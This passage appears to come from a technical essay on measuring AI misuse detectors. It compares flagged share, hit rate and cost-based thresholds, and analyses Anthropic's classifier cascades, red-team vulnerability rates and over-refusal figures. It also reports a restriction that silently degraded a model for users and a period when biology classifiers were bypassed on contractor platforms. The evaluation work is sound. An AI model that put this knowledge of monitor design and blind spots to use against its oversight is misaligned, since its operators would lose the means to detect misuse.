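Subtracting the flagged share from the hit rate avoids the small denominator. The difference, $h-s$, is zero for a random flagger and close to one for an excellent detector when harm is rare. Molchan and Keilis-Borok defend it as the share of events that an earthquake forecaster catches beyond the share expected by chance with the same amount of alarm. The difference for a whole territory is also the average of the differences for its regions, weighted by each region's share of the earthquakes.

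Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues chose their thresholds by this measure. For earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more, the best setting put 28% of the region under alarm and caught 51 of 55, a difference of 0.65 and a gain of only 3.3. They fitted the thresholds to the same earthquakes, so they present these figures as an upper bound on the method's skill. *Integrating b-Value and Background Seismicity Rate for Spatial Earthquake Forecasting* (Mousavi, Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another Iranian mountain range, found that gain was highest with alarms in a tiny part of the region, while the difference was larger with broad alarms. One such broad alarm covered 36% of the area and caught more than 80% of the earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more.

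Mousavi and colleagues consider the setting with the largest difference the best balance between detection and the cost of alarms, but this is true only for one ratio of costs. Maximizing $h-s$ is the same as minimizing the sum of the miss rate and the flagged share, so it minimizes total cost only if missing every harmful unit costs as much as inspecting all traffic. In the running example, inspecting everything at $5 an exchange would cost $50 million a day, so missing each of the 1,000 harmful exchanges would have to cost $50,000. If harm were ten times rarer, the same criterion would imply a cost of $500,000 a miss, only because there would be fewer harmful exchanges.

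The difference is also too insensitive to the flagged share for comparing misuse detectors. A detector that catches 90% of the harm by flagging 0.1% of traffic scores 0.899, and one that must flag 1% to catch the same amount scores 0.890. Their scores are almost equal, although the second detector requires ten times as many inspections.

### Averages over the left end of the curve

The partial area under the hit-rate curve can also serve as a summary, averaging the hit rate over small budgets up to a chosen limit. Up to a flagged share of 0.1%, the average hit rate is about 35% for A and 72% for B.

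Drug researchers often use a smoother version called Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of receiver operating characteristic, or BEDROC. Truchon and Bayly introduced it in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (2007). They showed that the average rank of the binders, AUC, and the area under the hit-rate curve are all poor measures when only the top of the list matters. They also criticized the enrichment factor for ignoring how molecules are ordered within each side of the cutoff. For example, if an operator flags 10,000 exchanges, the enrichment factor is the same whether the hits are the first 500 flags or the last 500.

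BEDROC gives each harmful unit a weight of $e^{-\alpha x}$, where $x$ is its position in the ranking as a share of the whole list and $\alpha$ is a number the evaluator chooses. It adds up the weights and rescales the total so that 0 means all harmful units are at the bottom and 1 means they are all at the top. If $\alpha\pi$ is much smaller than 1, integration by parts gives

$$\text{BEDROC}\approx\alpha\int_0^1 e^{-\alpha s}\,h(s)\,ds$$

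This is an average of the hit rate over all possible budgets, weighted towards small budgets, with an average budget of $1/\alpha$. *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies* likewise describes $1/\alpha$ as the fraction of the list where the weight matters. A common choice, $\alpha=20$, puts most of the weight on the top few per cent of the list, which is much too broad for an operator who can inspect only 0.1%. That operator would need an $\alpha$ of about 1,000. If half the test set is harmful, $\alpha\pi$ would then be 500, far outside the range where the score has this simple meaning.

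The summaries for A and B, at a prevalence of 0.01%, are:

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Hit rate at a flagged share of 0.1% | 46% | 79% |
| Gain at a flagged share of 0.1% | 460 | 790 |
| Largest difference, and where it occurs | 0.87, at 6.7% | 0.89, at 3.2% |
| Average hit rate up to a flagged share of 0.1% | 35% | 72% |
| BEDROC with $\alpha=20$ | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| BEDROC with $\alpha=1{,}000$ | 0.42 | 0.78 |
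| Flagged share for a 90% hit rate | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Flagged share for a 99% hit rate | 25% | 46.5% |

According to *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, Nicholls found that AUC and BEDROC correlate in simulations and concluded that AUC is sufficient. But two scores can correlate across many detectors and still rank a particular pair differently, as they do here. More recent work, such as *Molecular function-guided unsupervised similarity-based enrichment for low-data virtual screening*, still reports the enrichment factor at 1% together with BEDROC, because a high AUC doesn't guarantee that the binders come early enough for anyone to test them.

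Nicholls also listed the properties a good metric needs, and *The power metric* quotes and extends that list. It includes robustness, simple error bounds, ease of interpretation and the absence of free parameters. BEDROC fails the last requirement because it has a free parameter, $\alpha$. The flagged share at a required hit rate has one too, the hit rate itself, but an operator can defend "we must catch nine in ten" to a manager or a regulator more easily than an $\alpha$ of 1,000.

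Truchon and Bayly's objection to a single cutoff matters less for misuse detection. If an operator inspects every flagged exchange, the order of those exchanges affects only how soon the operator finds the hits, and the operator never looks at exchanges below the threshold. An average over budgets is most useful when the budget is still undecided.

### The case for the flagged share at a required hit rate

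The best headline number for a misuse detector is usually the flagged share at a required hit rate, mainly because inspection is limited and the operator has to plan for the number of flags. The operator can get that number directly from the flagged share but can't get it from AUC.

Counting harmful and harmless flags together loses little information, because nearly all flags are false when harm is rare. To reach a hit rate of 90%, detector A flags about 429,000 exchanges a day, of which 900 are harmful. Precision is less helpful here because 0.2% for A and 0.6% for B look equally poor, although A needs almost three times as many inspections.

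The operator can also measure the flagged share by counting flags, without labels. Measuring the hit rate requires examples known to be harmful, but the operator can collect these separately, as Brocidiacono and colleagues do with binders.

The argument so far supports counting flags, but it equally supports reporting the hit rate at a fixed budget. Fixing the hit rate instead makes sense only if the operator can say how much misuse it is prepared to miss. For the gravest misuse, fixing the hit rate seems right, since a company can hire reviewers or buy computing time but cannot make a missed attack less harmful. A small company that can afford only five reviewers should fix the budget and report the hit rate.

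The measure is fragile when the required hit rate is very high. On a test set with 100 harmful examples, the flagged share at a 99% hit rate depends on the score of just one of them, the second-hardest to detect. At a 90% hit rate, it depends on the eleventh-hardest, which is less likely to be an outlier.

### Cheap inspections, costly flags and unequal harms

An operator has good reason to accept a larger flagged share if a second model can check the flags cheaply. At one cent per exchange, following up on a detector that flags a quarter of all traffic costs only $25,000 a day in the running example. The flagged share still matters, because someone has to pay for the second model's work and deal with what it passes on. An operator using a second model should report a flagged share for each stage, since a flag that reaches a person costs far more than one that reaches a model.

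Even within a single stage, some flags may take longer to review than others. A reviewer may dismiss a question about a video game in seconds, while a question about viral genetics may take a biologist an hour. The operator can account for this by weighting each flag by its inspection cost, so that the flagged share becomes the cost of inspecting the flagged traffic divided by the cost of inspecting all traffic. In Molchan and Keilis-Borok's theory, each region can likewise have its own cost of alarm and therefore its own threshold. If a miss costs $10,000 in every subject, the operator should flag an exchange that costs $5 to inspect when its chance of being harmful exceeds 1 in 2,000, but one that costs $50 only when the chance exceeds 1 in 200.

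A more serious objection is that the hit rate ignores severity. Suppose that 990 of the day's 1,000 harmful exchanges are attempts at petty fraud and ten are requests for help with a biological weapon. A detector that misses all ten can still have a hit rate of 99%. *Strategic Key Performance Indicators for AI in Lead Optimization* makes a similar complaint about enrichment factors, a measure used in drug research. It calls them insufficient because they don't capture the value of the molecules found, and recommends also tracking the share of hits that chemists choose to develop.

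Setting a separate required hit rate for each kind of harm is more transparent than weighting each harmful example by its severity and computing a single hit rate. An operator might require 99% for biological weapons and 80% for fraud, and report the share of traffic that must be flagged to reach each. With severity weights, a few severe examples would dominate the result, and readers would have to trust the weights.

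### A surge in harmful traffic

The flagged share distinguishes poorly between detectors when harm is common. Suppose an attacker floods the service so that 5% of the day's 10 million exchanges are harmful. Even a perfect detector must flag 5% of traffic to catch them all, and 4.5% to catch 90%. The detector in the running example, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would flag 4.6%.

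That is 42 times its usual flagged share, although the detector is as good as before and 98% of its flags are now correct. Its gain falls from 826 to about 20, the most any detector can reach at this prevalence. Prevalence also limits the hit rate at a fixed budget. An operator who can inspect only 0.1% of this traffic can catch at most 2% of the harm, even with a perfect detector.

The remedy is to subtract what a perfect detector would have to flag for the same hit rate:

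$$s-\pi h=(1-\pi)f$$

The remainder is the share of all traffic that the detector flags wrongly. It is 0.100% on an ordinary day and 0.095% during the surge, so the detector's quality has hardly changed. The full 4.6% is still the right number for planning, because the operator has to handle all 460,000 flags. But an evaluator comparing detectors across periods with different prevalence should also report the excess or the false-positive rate, and needs an estimate of the prevalence to compute either.

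### Choosing the threshold by cost

An operator who can put a price on inspections and misses doesn't need to fix a hit rate or a budget in advance. Let an inspection cost $c$ and a missed harmful unit cost $m$. With $N$ units of traffic, the total cost is

$$C=N\left[\,c\,s+m\,\pi\,(1-h)\,\right]$$

Flagging slightly more traffic adds $c\,\Delta s$ to the expression in brackets and removes $m\pi\,\Delta h$ from it. More flagging therefore pays as long as the slope of the hit-rate curve is above $c/(m\pi)$, and the operator should stop where

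$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\frac{c}{m\,\pi}$$

If an inspection costs $5, a miss costs $10,000 and prevalence is 0.01%, the slope at which to stop is 5 / (10,000 × 0.0001) = 5. For detector A, a score $t$ is $e^{3t-4.5}$ times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones, and at this low prevalence that ratio is almost exactly the slope. The ratio equals 5 at a score of about 2.04. A threshold at that score flags 2.1% of traffic and catches 83% of harmful exchanges.

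The operator would spend $1.05 million a day inspecting about 209,000 exchanges and lose $1.68 million to the roughly 168 harmful ones it missed, for a total of $2.7 million. Inspecting nothing would cost $10 million and inspecting everything $50 million. Only one flag in 250 would be right. Just above the threshold, one exchange in 2,000 would be harmful, which equals the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a miss. At the same costs, detector B should flag 0.75% of traffic. It would catch 88% of the harm for a total of $1.6 million, so replacing A with B would save about $1.1 million a day.

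The weak point is the price of a miss, which few operators could state to within a factor of ten. Detector A's best setting changes a great deal over that range:

| Cost of a miss | Slope at which to stop | Flagged share | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50 | 0.26% | 58% |
| $10,000 | 5 | 2.1% | 83% |
| $100,000 | 0.5 | 10% | 96% |

An error in the prevalence has the same effect, because only the product $m\pi$ matters. If harm is ten times rarer than the operator believes and a miss costs $10,000, the first row applies.

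The calculation can be more useful in reverse, to find the cost of a miss that an existing budget implies. If an operator uses A and flags 0.1% of traffic, the slope at that point is about 120. With inspections at $5 each, flagging that share is the right choice only if a miss costs about $410. An operator who thinks a miss costs far more than that has a reason to ask for more reviewers or a better detector.

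### When a cost rule is optimal

Molchan and Keilis-Borok's proof that such a threshold is optimal holds only under three conditions. The pattern of events and of the information used to predict them must stay the same over time, so that long-run averages converge. The loss must depend only on the share of events missed and the share of time under alarm, and must rise with both. Finally, if two strategies each keep the loss below some level, alternating between them at random must keep it below that level too.

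These conditions do not require constant costs. If each inspection costs more than the one before because reviewers work overtime, the rule still holds, with the cost of the final inspection in place of $c$. The rule can fail when there is a large fixed cost, such as the cost of setting up a review team. The operator then has to compare the best setting with inspecting nothing, because the slope alone is not enough to choose between them.

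The proof also assumes that the forecaster ranks situations by their true probability given the available information. A detector that ranks them badly can still apply the rule to its own curve, but a better use of the same information might lead to a smaller loss. Molchan and Keilis-Borok add that the probabilities need to be accurate only near the threshold. In the example above, the detector must distinguish an exchange with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful from one with a 1 in 4,000 chance, but it doesn't need to distinguish a 30% chance from a 60% chance.

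Costs of switching alarms on and off break the rule even in very simple cases. Molchan and Keilis-Borok mention events that occur at random, at a rate that rises and falls on a known schedule. If every switch costs something, leaving the alarm on through a short lull may be cheaper. Similarly, an operator who calls in extra reviewers for a busy period may save nothing by sending them home for an hour.

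The assumption of a stable pattern is also less safe for misuse than for earthquakes, because people who learn which requests get through will send more of them. Under the cost rule, the operator of detector A would inspect 54% of all traffic during the surge described above, at about $27 million a day. That follows only if the 500,000th miss costs as much as the first and reviewers are available at the usual price, and neither is likely. If the surge comes from a single source, one confirmed hit may be enough to shut it down, so the loss no longer depends only on how many harmful exchanges the detector misses.

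## What counts as inspection and what counts as traffic

The calculations so far treat traffic as one stream of exchanges and mostly assume that every inspection takes the same amount of work. In deployed systems, an inspection ranges from a calculation that takes almost no compute to an hour of a biologist's time, and companies count flags per request, per session or per task. Two published flagged shares are comparable only if they use the same kind of inspection and the same unit of traffic.

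### Four kinds of inspection

The inspection that uses the least compute is a score from a small detector that screens everything. Anthropic's help page for Claude Fable 5 says that automated checks run on every user request, so in this sense the inspected share is 100%. If the score is high, the screen may escalate the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute. The user normally notices neither step. The system may then block the request or reroute it to a weaker model. Finally, a person may read the exchange.

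These shares can differ enormously within one system. The newest system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* escalated about 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%. In the running example of 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean:

| Kind of inspection | Share of traffic | Exchanges a day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by the screen | 100% | 10,000,000 | Almost none |
| Escalated to a second classifier | 5.5% | 550,000 | Computing time |
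| Refused | 0.05% | 5,000 | Users' patience |

A company could truthfully call any of these the share of traffic it inspects. The paper gives no share for reading by people.

Blocking and rerouting also affect users differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's apps send flagged requests to a weaker model and notify the user. When software calls the model directly, the default is to block the request and return a reason. An app user therefore gets a slightly worse answer, while a block may stop a customer's program from working. If the program then sends the blocked question to another model, the logs contain two requests for one question.

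### What a cascade costs and what it can catch

Let $c_1$ be the cost of screening one exchange, $e$ the escalated share and $c_2$ the cost of the second stage. Every exchange incurs the first cost and only escalated ones incur the second, so the average cost per exchange is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

The cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on everything as long as $e<1-c_1/c_2$.

Anthropic's first cascade had a screen that cost about a third as much as the second stage, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second stage on everything. The screen accounts for 77% of that, matching the figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Escalating less traffic could have cut the total cost by no more than 23%.

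Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced the screen with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already produces internally while writing its answer. The probe therefore adds almost no compute. With $c_1$ near zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives 0.055 times the compute of the full second stage. The first cascade needs 7.9 times as much, and the paper reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

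If the second stage costs one cent per exchange, using it on all traffic in the running example would cost $100,000 a day. The first cascade would cost about $43,000 and the one with the probe $5,500. Having people read the 5,000 refused exchanges at $5 each would add $25,000. An operator with human reviewers should therefore worry much more about the share of traffic that reaches people than about the share that reaches the second classifier.

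A cascade's hit rate is a product. If the screen escalates a share $h_1$ of harmful exchanges and the second stage flags a share $h_2$ of those, then

$$h=h_1h_2\le h_1$$

The second stage cannot catch harmful exchanges that the screen fails to escalate. If detector A from the earlier examples were the screen and escalated 5.5% of traffic, it would escalate 92% of harmful exchanges. The cascade would then miss at least 8% of harmful exchanges, even with a perfect second stage.

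The researchers therefore set the threshold of the first cascade's screen so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from earlier attacks on their systems. They fixed the hit rate and accepted whatever share of traffic they had to escalate to reach it. According to the paper, OpenAI's first stage is a topic filter, which in biology determines only whether the content is about biology. It probably has a high hit rate, but it will also escalate many homework questions.

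The second stage can also discard many true alarms. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that in Anthropic's monitoring of the AI agents its staff use, later filtering cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases removed most of the true ones. A hit rate measured on the first stage alone can therefore greatly overstate what the whole system catches.

### Why it helps if the stages make different mistakes

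Suppose a screen wrongly flags 10% of harmless exchanges, a second stage alone would wrongly flag 0.1%, and the system refuses only what both flag. If the screen also flags every harmless exchange that the second stage flags, the system wrongly refuses 0.1%. If the two stages' false alarms are unrelated, it wrongly refuses only 0.01%. In that case, the operator can lower the second stage's threshold and catch more harm for the same number of refusals.

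A strict cascade benefits when its stages raise different false alarms, but it catches fewer harmful exchanges when they miss different ones. If each of two stages misses 5% of harmful exchanges and they miss the same ones, the cascade catches 95%. If their misses are unrelated, it catches only about 90%, because a miss at either stage lets the exchange through.

Anthropic's newest system avoids part of this loss by combining the two scores. For an escalated exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both expressed as log-odds. A very high score from the probe can therefore outweigh a fairly low one from the classifier. Combining the scores doesn't help catch harmful exchanges that the probe never escalated.

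Averaging helps because unrelated errors partly cancel out. If an operator averages detector A's scores with those of an equally good detector, the mean scores of harmful and harmless exchanges stay 3 apart, but the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores among harmful exchanges and also among harmless ones. At a flagged share of 0.1%, the pair would catch:

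| Correlation between the scores | Hit rate of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 46% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 87% |

A second detector that errs exactly like the first adds nothing, however good it is.

The researchers tested this on exchanges from people they had asked to attack the system. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it takes less compute. The researchers chose the weights on the same test set they used to report results, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

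The correlation between the probe and the classifier was measured only on attacks, so it doesn't show whether they raise different false alarms. The probe did flag more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic has nevertheless used the design again. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Claude Opus 5 that reads every request and passes flagged ones to a second stage.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ as a measurement

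*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, compares four systems for stopping help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest judges requests and answers separately. The exchange classifier judges each answer together with the request that led to it, and both cascades do the same. The results are:

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Customer traffic refused |
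|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cascading accounts for only part of the reduction in the cost column. The first cascade cut the cost 5.4-fold compared with the exchange classifier, but a threefold cut came from a more efficient second-stage model alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the newest adds about 1%.

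The researchers set the thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier each refused 0.1% of it, and so did the second stage of the first cascade when it ran alone. On Anthropic's customer traffic, these three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. An operator who plans staffing from a public dataset could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly three. (In this case the error would be on the safe side, but nothing guarantees that for another company's customers.)

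The 0.05% for the newest system comes from a shadow deployment, in which a detector scores live traffic but nothing happens to the flagged exchanges. It ran on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Because the system didn't refuse any requests, it gave users no reason to rephrase a question and try again. Such retries may change the share of traffic flagged once the system does refuse requests.

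Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which refused 0.38% of production traffic. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is only about a third. The newest system refuses about 40% more traffic than the first cascade, which suggests that making the system more robust and cheaper to run left users somewhat worse off.

Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The false-positive rate is therefore lower if any of the refusals were correct. The flagged share also limits how common harmful queries can be, because correct flags make up $\pi h$ of traffic. If the system caught 90% of attempts to get help with such weapons, those attempts could be at most 0.056% of traffic.

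The vulnerability column is harder to interpret. It comes from red-teamers, people a company invites to attack its system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Dividing the number of such attacks by the number of attempts shows roughly how much effort it takes to break the system, but not what share of harmful exchanges the detector misses.

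A separate test comes closer to measuring a miss rate. The researchers ran their detectors on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers, with thresholds that flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. That figure is for the probe alone, not the deployed cascade.

The differences between the four systems' vulnerability rates are also based on very few events. If the oldest and newest systems were equally hard to break, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newest about one time in seven. Even that calculation assumes that attempts are independent, although one person may make thousands of similar attempts. The researchers also changed the prizes and questions between rounds, and the systems did not all guard the same language model.

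The harmful cases in this evaluation come from red-teamers, and the shares of traffic refused come from customer traffic. Measuring the two separately is sensible, since nobody could label enough live traffic to find rare harm. But the result applies to real misuse only if real misuse resembles the red-teamers' attempts. Real misuse is probably cruder on average, because red-teamers study the detector and earn money for beating it, so the test may understate how much ordinary misuse the system would catch.

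A vulnerability rate depends partly on who does the attacking, however, and the most capable attackers may do much better than the red-teamers. Experts outside the bounty programme broke the first cascade across the board, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties took weeks or months.

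### Requests, sessions and tasks

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That looks up to a hundred times worse than the 0.05% above, but the 0.05% is a share of queries, and a session counts as flagged if any exchange in it triggers the safeguards. If each exchange has probability $p$ of a flag, independently of the others, the flagged share of sessions with $n$ exchanges is

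$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a flag rate of 0.05% per exchange, this gives:

| Exchanges per session | Flagged share of sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

If each session had 100 exchanges and flags were independent, the two figures would describe almost the same flag rate. Real flags cluster, since someone who spends an hour asking about viruses may trigger twenty in one session, so a given number of flags falls in a smaller share of sessions. Converting one figure into the other would require data on session length and on how flags cluster within sessions.

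Fable 5's safeguards probably flag more exchanges than the weapons classifiers, because they cover far more. At launch they covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

Counting accounts would give another figure. Suppose every account has 30 sessions a month and 5% of all sessions contain a flag. If the flags fall at random, 79% of accounts see at least one in a month. If they are concentrated in as few accounts as possible, only 5% do. The real share is probably well below 79% because a few organisations tend to produce many of the flags.

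A larger unit can also raise the hit rate. A detector that catches half of all harmful exchanges will catch 97% of sessions that contain five of them, provided that its misses are independent. But a user may have what they came for by the third exchange, and a flag on the fifth would come too late to prevent that. An operator who wants to block misuse should therefore count a session as caught only if the flag comes in time. A late flag still has some value to an operator who wants to find and ban the user.

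The choice of traffic matters as much as the unit. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results for Fable 5 from two outside companies that test models. Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its test collection, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, because the testers chose the questions and customers ask mostly about other things.

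Fable 5 has a separate restriction on helping to build competing frontier models. A figure of about 0.03% of traffic has circulated for it, but Anthropic's description in the *System Card*, as revised on 11 June, gives no share. Anthropic describes the classifiers as narrowly targeted and expects them not to affect the vast majority of AI development or research. Even if 0.03% is right, it isn't comparable with 5% of sessions.

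At first, only Anthropic could have checked the figure, because users could not see when the restriction was applied. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, recounts that the restriction originally made the model less effective without users' knowledge. Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made it visible.

### Did the retuned biology classifier keep its hit rate?

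An August 2026 update aimed at everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic still reroutes requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to Claude Opus 5. The 85% figure covers the company's products as a whole, and the drop in any one of them may have been quite different. An app where many people ask about their health had more needless fallbacks to remove than a coding tool.

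The reductions also vary by subject. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions with the September models, but roughly 60% per session in cybersecurity, and only for some users.

We can infer almost nothing about the hit rate from an 85% fall in flags, because nearly all flags are false when harm is rare. Suppose an operator of detector A raises the threshold until the flagged share falls from 10% to 1.5%, an 85% cut. The hit rate then falls from 96% to 80%. A better detector could make the same cut without losing any hits, and users would notice no difference.

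Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from internal and external experts and retrained the classifier on new data, which goes beyond raising a threshold. It also published a diagram in which the boundary moves through a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless and stops before the dual-use ones. The diagram illustrates the aim of the change and contains no measurements.

Anthropic states that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no hit rate for either version, and "generally" could cover a loss of one harmful request in a hundred or one in ten. Most of the 85% probably came from requests that no serious attacker would need, since the old classifier blocked almost all of biology. That makes a large loss of hits less likely, but this inference rests on the design of the update rather than on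 a measurement.

The October results from automated red-teaming don't settle the matter either. They come from bounties between April and September 2026, a period that includes the update, but they compare human attackers with an automated one rather than one classifier with another. The direct test would be to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publish both hit rates. The test set should include many requests close to the new boundary, where a loss is most likely.

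### Traffic outside the count

All these shares leave out traffic that never reached a detector. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced the 133 million exchanges mentioned earlier. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no flag reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, many of them without screening that could have stopped even a fairly unskilled attacker.

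Suppose a share $u$ of all harmful exchanges takes a route that bypasses the detector. The hit rate over all traffic is then

$$h_{\text{all}}=(1-u)\,h$$

If a detector catches 90% of the harm it screens but a fifth of all harm bypasses it, it catches only 72% of the total. The flagged share does not reflect this loss. It stays the same if the operator leaves unscreened traffic out of the denominator, and it falls if the operator includes that traffic, which looks like an improvement. The share of harm that bypasses the detector, $u$, can be much larger than the unscreened route's share of traffic, because people who intend harm have a reason to look for such a route.

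Claude Sonnet 5 later searched this traffic. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts and another 30 chosen at random from deliberate red-teaming. They found a few potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

At the 0.05% rate from the shadow deployment, the production classifiers would have refused about 66,500 of these exchanges, but the search flagged only 1,197 transcripts. Contractors may have asked about biology far less often than customers do, or the search may have had a much higher threshold, in which case it could have missed a lot.

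The search also covered only what people wrote, not the models' answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judging answers together with requests roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities.

Anthropic concluded from the discovery that similar problems it doesn't know of are more likely. It also disclosed another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without biology classifiers for about two weeks of that period. An operator can look for such gaps by comparing the number of exchanges its models answered with the number its detectors scored. The comparison needs no labels, but the setting that turns off the detectors must not also turn off the count of answers.

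## Estimating the hit rate when harm is rare and mostly unlabelled

An operator can measure the flagged share by counting, but the hit rate also depends on the harmful exchanges that the detector let through. With $T$ for the harmful exchanges among the flags, as before, and $M$ for the misses,

$$h=\frac{T}{T+M}$$

In the running example, reviewers can find $T$ by reading the 10,899 exchanges flagged each day. The other 9,989,101 are unlabelled, and only 100 of them, or about one in 100,000, are harmful.

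### A random sample of unflagged traffic

Suppose staff label 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges at $5 each, for a total cost of $150,000. Such a sample contains 0.3 harmful exchanges on average, and about three in four samples contain none.

If a share $p$ of unflagged traffic is harmful, the chance that $n$ independent draws contain no harm is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean sample therefore gives an upper limit of $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 patients. (The Wilson interval used earlier for false alarms is two-sided and gives a slightly higher limit, about $3.8/n$.)

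If 30,000 labels all come back clean, the upper limit on misses is 0.01% of unflagged traffic, or about 1,000. With 900 hits, the hit rate could be as low as 900/1,900, or 47%, although the true rate is 90%. To show that the hit rate is at least 80%, the operator would need about 133,000 labels with no harmful exchanges among them. Because there are actually 100 misses, a sample of that size would be clean only about one time in four. Finding ten of the misses by random sampling would take about a million labels and cost $5 million.

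The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. An operator who had labelled only 3,000 exchanges would get a limit of 10,000 misses, and a manager who took that as the best guess would think the detector had become worse, when staff had only read fewer exchanges. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire in later calculations, even when people choose them to be cautious. It recommends starting from what one already knows about the rate and keeping the full range of uncertainty. Assuming no prior knowledge does not settle the estimate, because there are several standard ways to express that assumption. After 30,000 clean labels, a uniform prior (every miss rate equally likely in advance) gives an average of 333 misses, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 166.

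### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's emails for documents they must hand over to the other side. The null set is the documents that the search didn't return, and the elusion rate is the share of those documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate this rate with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the null set.

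FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* reproduces a July 2023 order from an Illinois patent case in which an elusion test indicated that a search had missed most of the relevant documents. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents. It then read 2,397 from the null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, the court's special master for the dispute, applied this rate to all 662,502 documents in the null set and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. On that estimate, the search had found only 54 of 584 relevant documents, or 9%.

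Even that estimate is very uncertain, because two finds in 2,397 give an exact 95% interval of 0.01% to 0.3%, or about 67 to 2,000 documents. The hit rate of that search could therefore be from 3% to 45%.

Favro explains that parties may agree to stop searching if the elusion rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. In the running example, a detector that flags nothing has an elusion rate of 0.01%, so it would pass this test. Adding irrelevant material to the null set also lowers the elusion rate. Deal Genius had collected two employees' entire mailboxes, including years not at issue, and Favro concluded that its low elusion rate could be misleading.

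He also pointed out that a further keyword search of the null set had found 28 documents, all relevant, and that none of these were in the sample. This is weaker evidence against the sample than it seems, because the sample covered only 0.4% of the null set and would miss all 28 about nine times in ten, even if Deal Genius did everything right. A sample of that size can't be expected to reveal much about rare documents.

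According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the usual sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and this led to "an odd fixation" on that number in the legal world. That margin is useless when the rate itself is 0.08%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately sampling can measure recall, partly by quoting margins of error that don't apply to recall.

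*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, adds that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. Likewise, if the operator in the running example counted all 10,899 flags as hits, they would get an inflated hit rate of 99%, even with a perfect count of the misses.

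### Sampling by score

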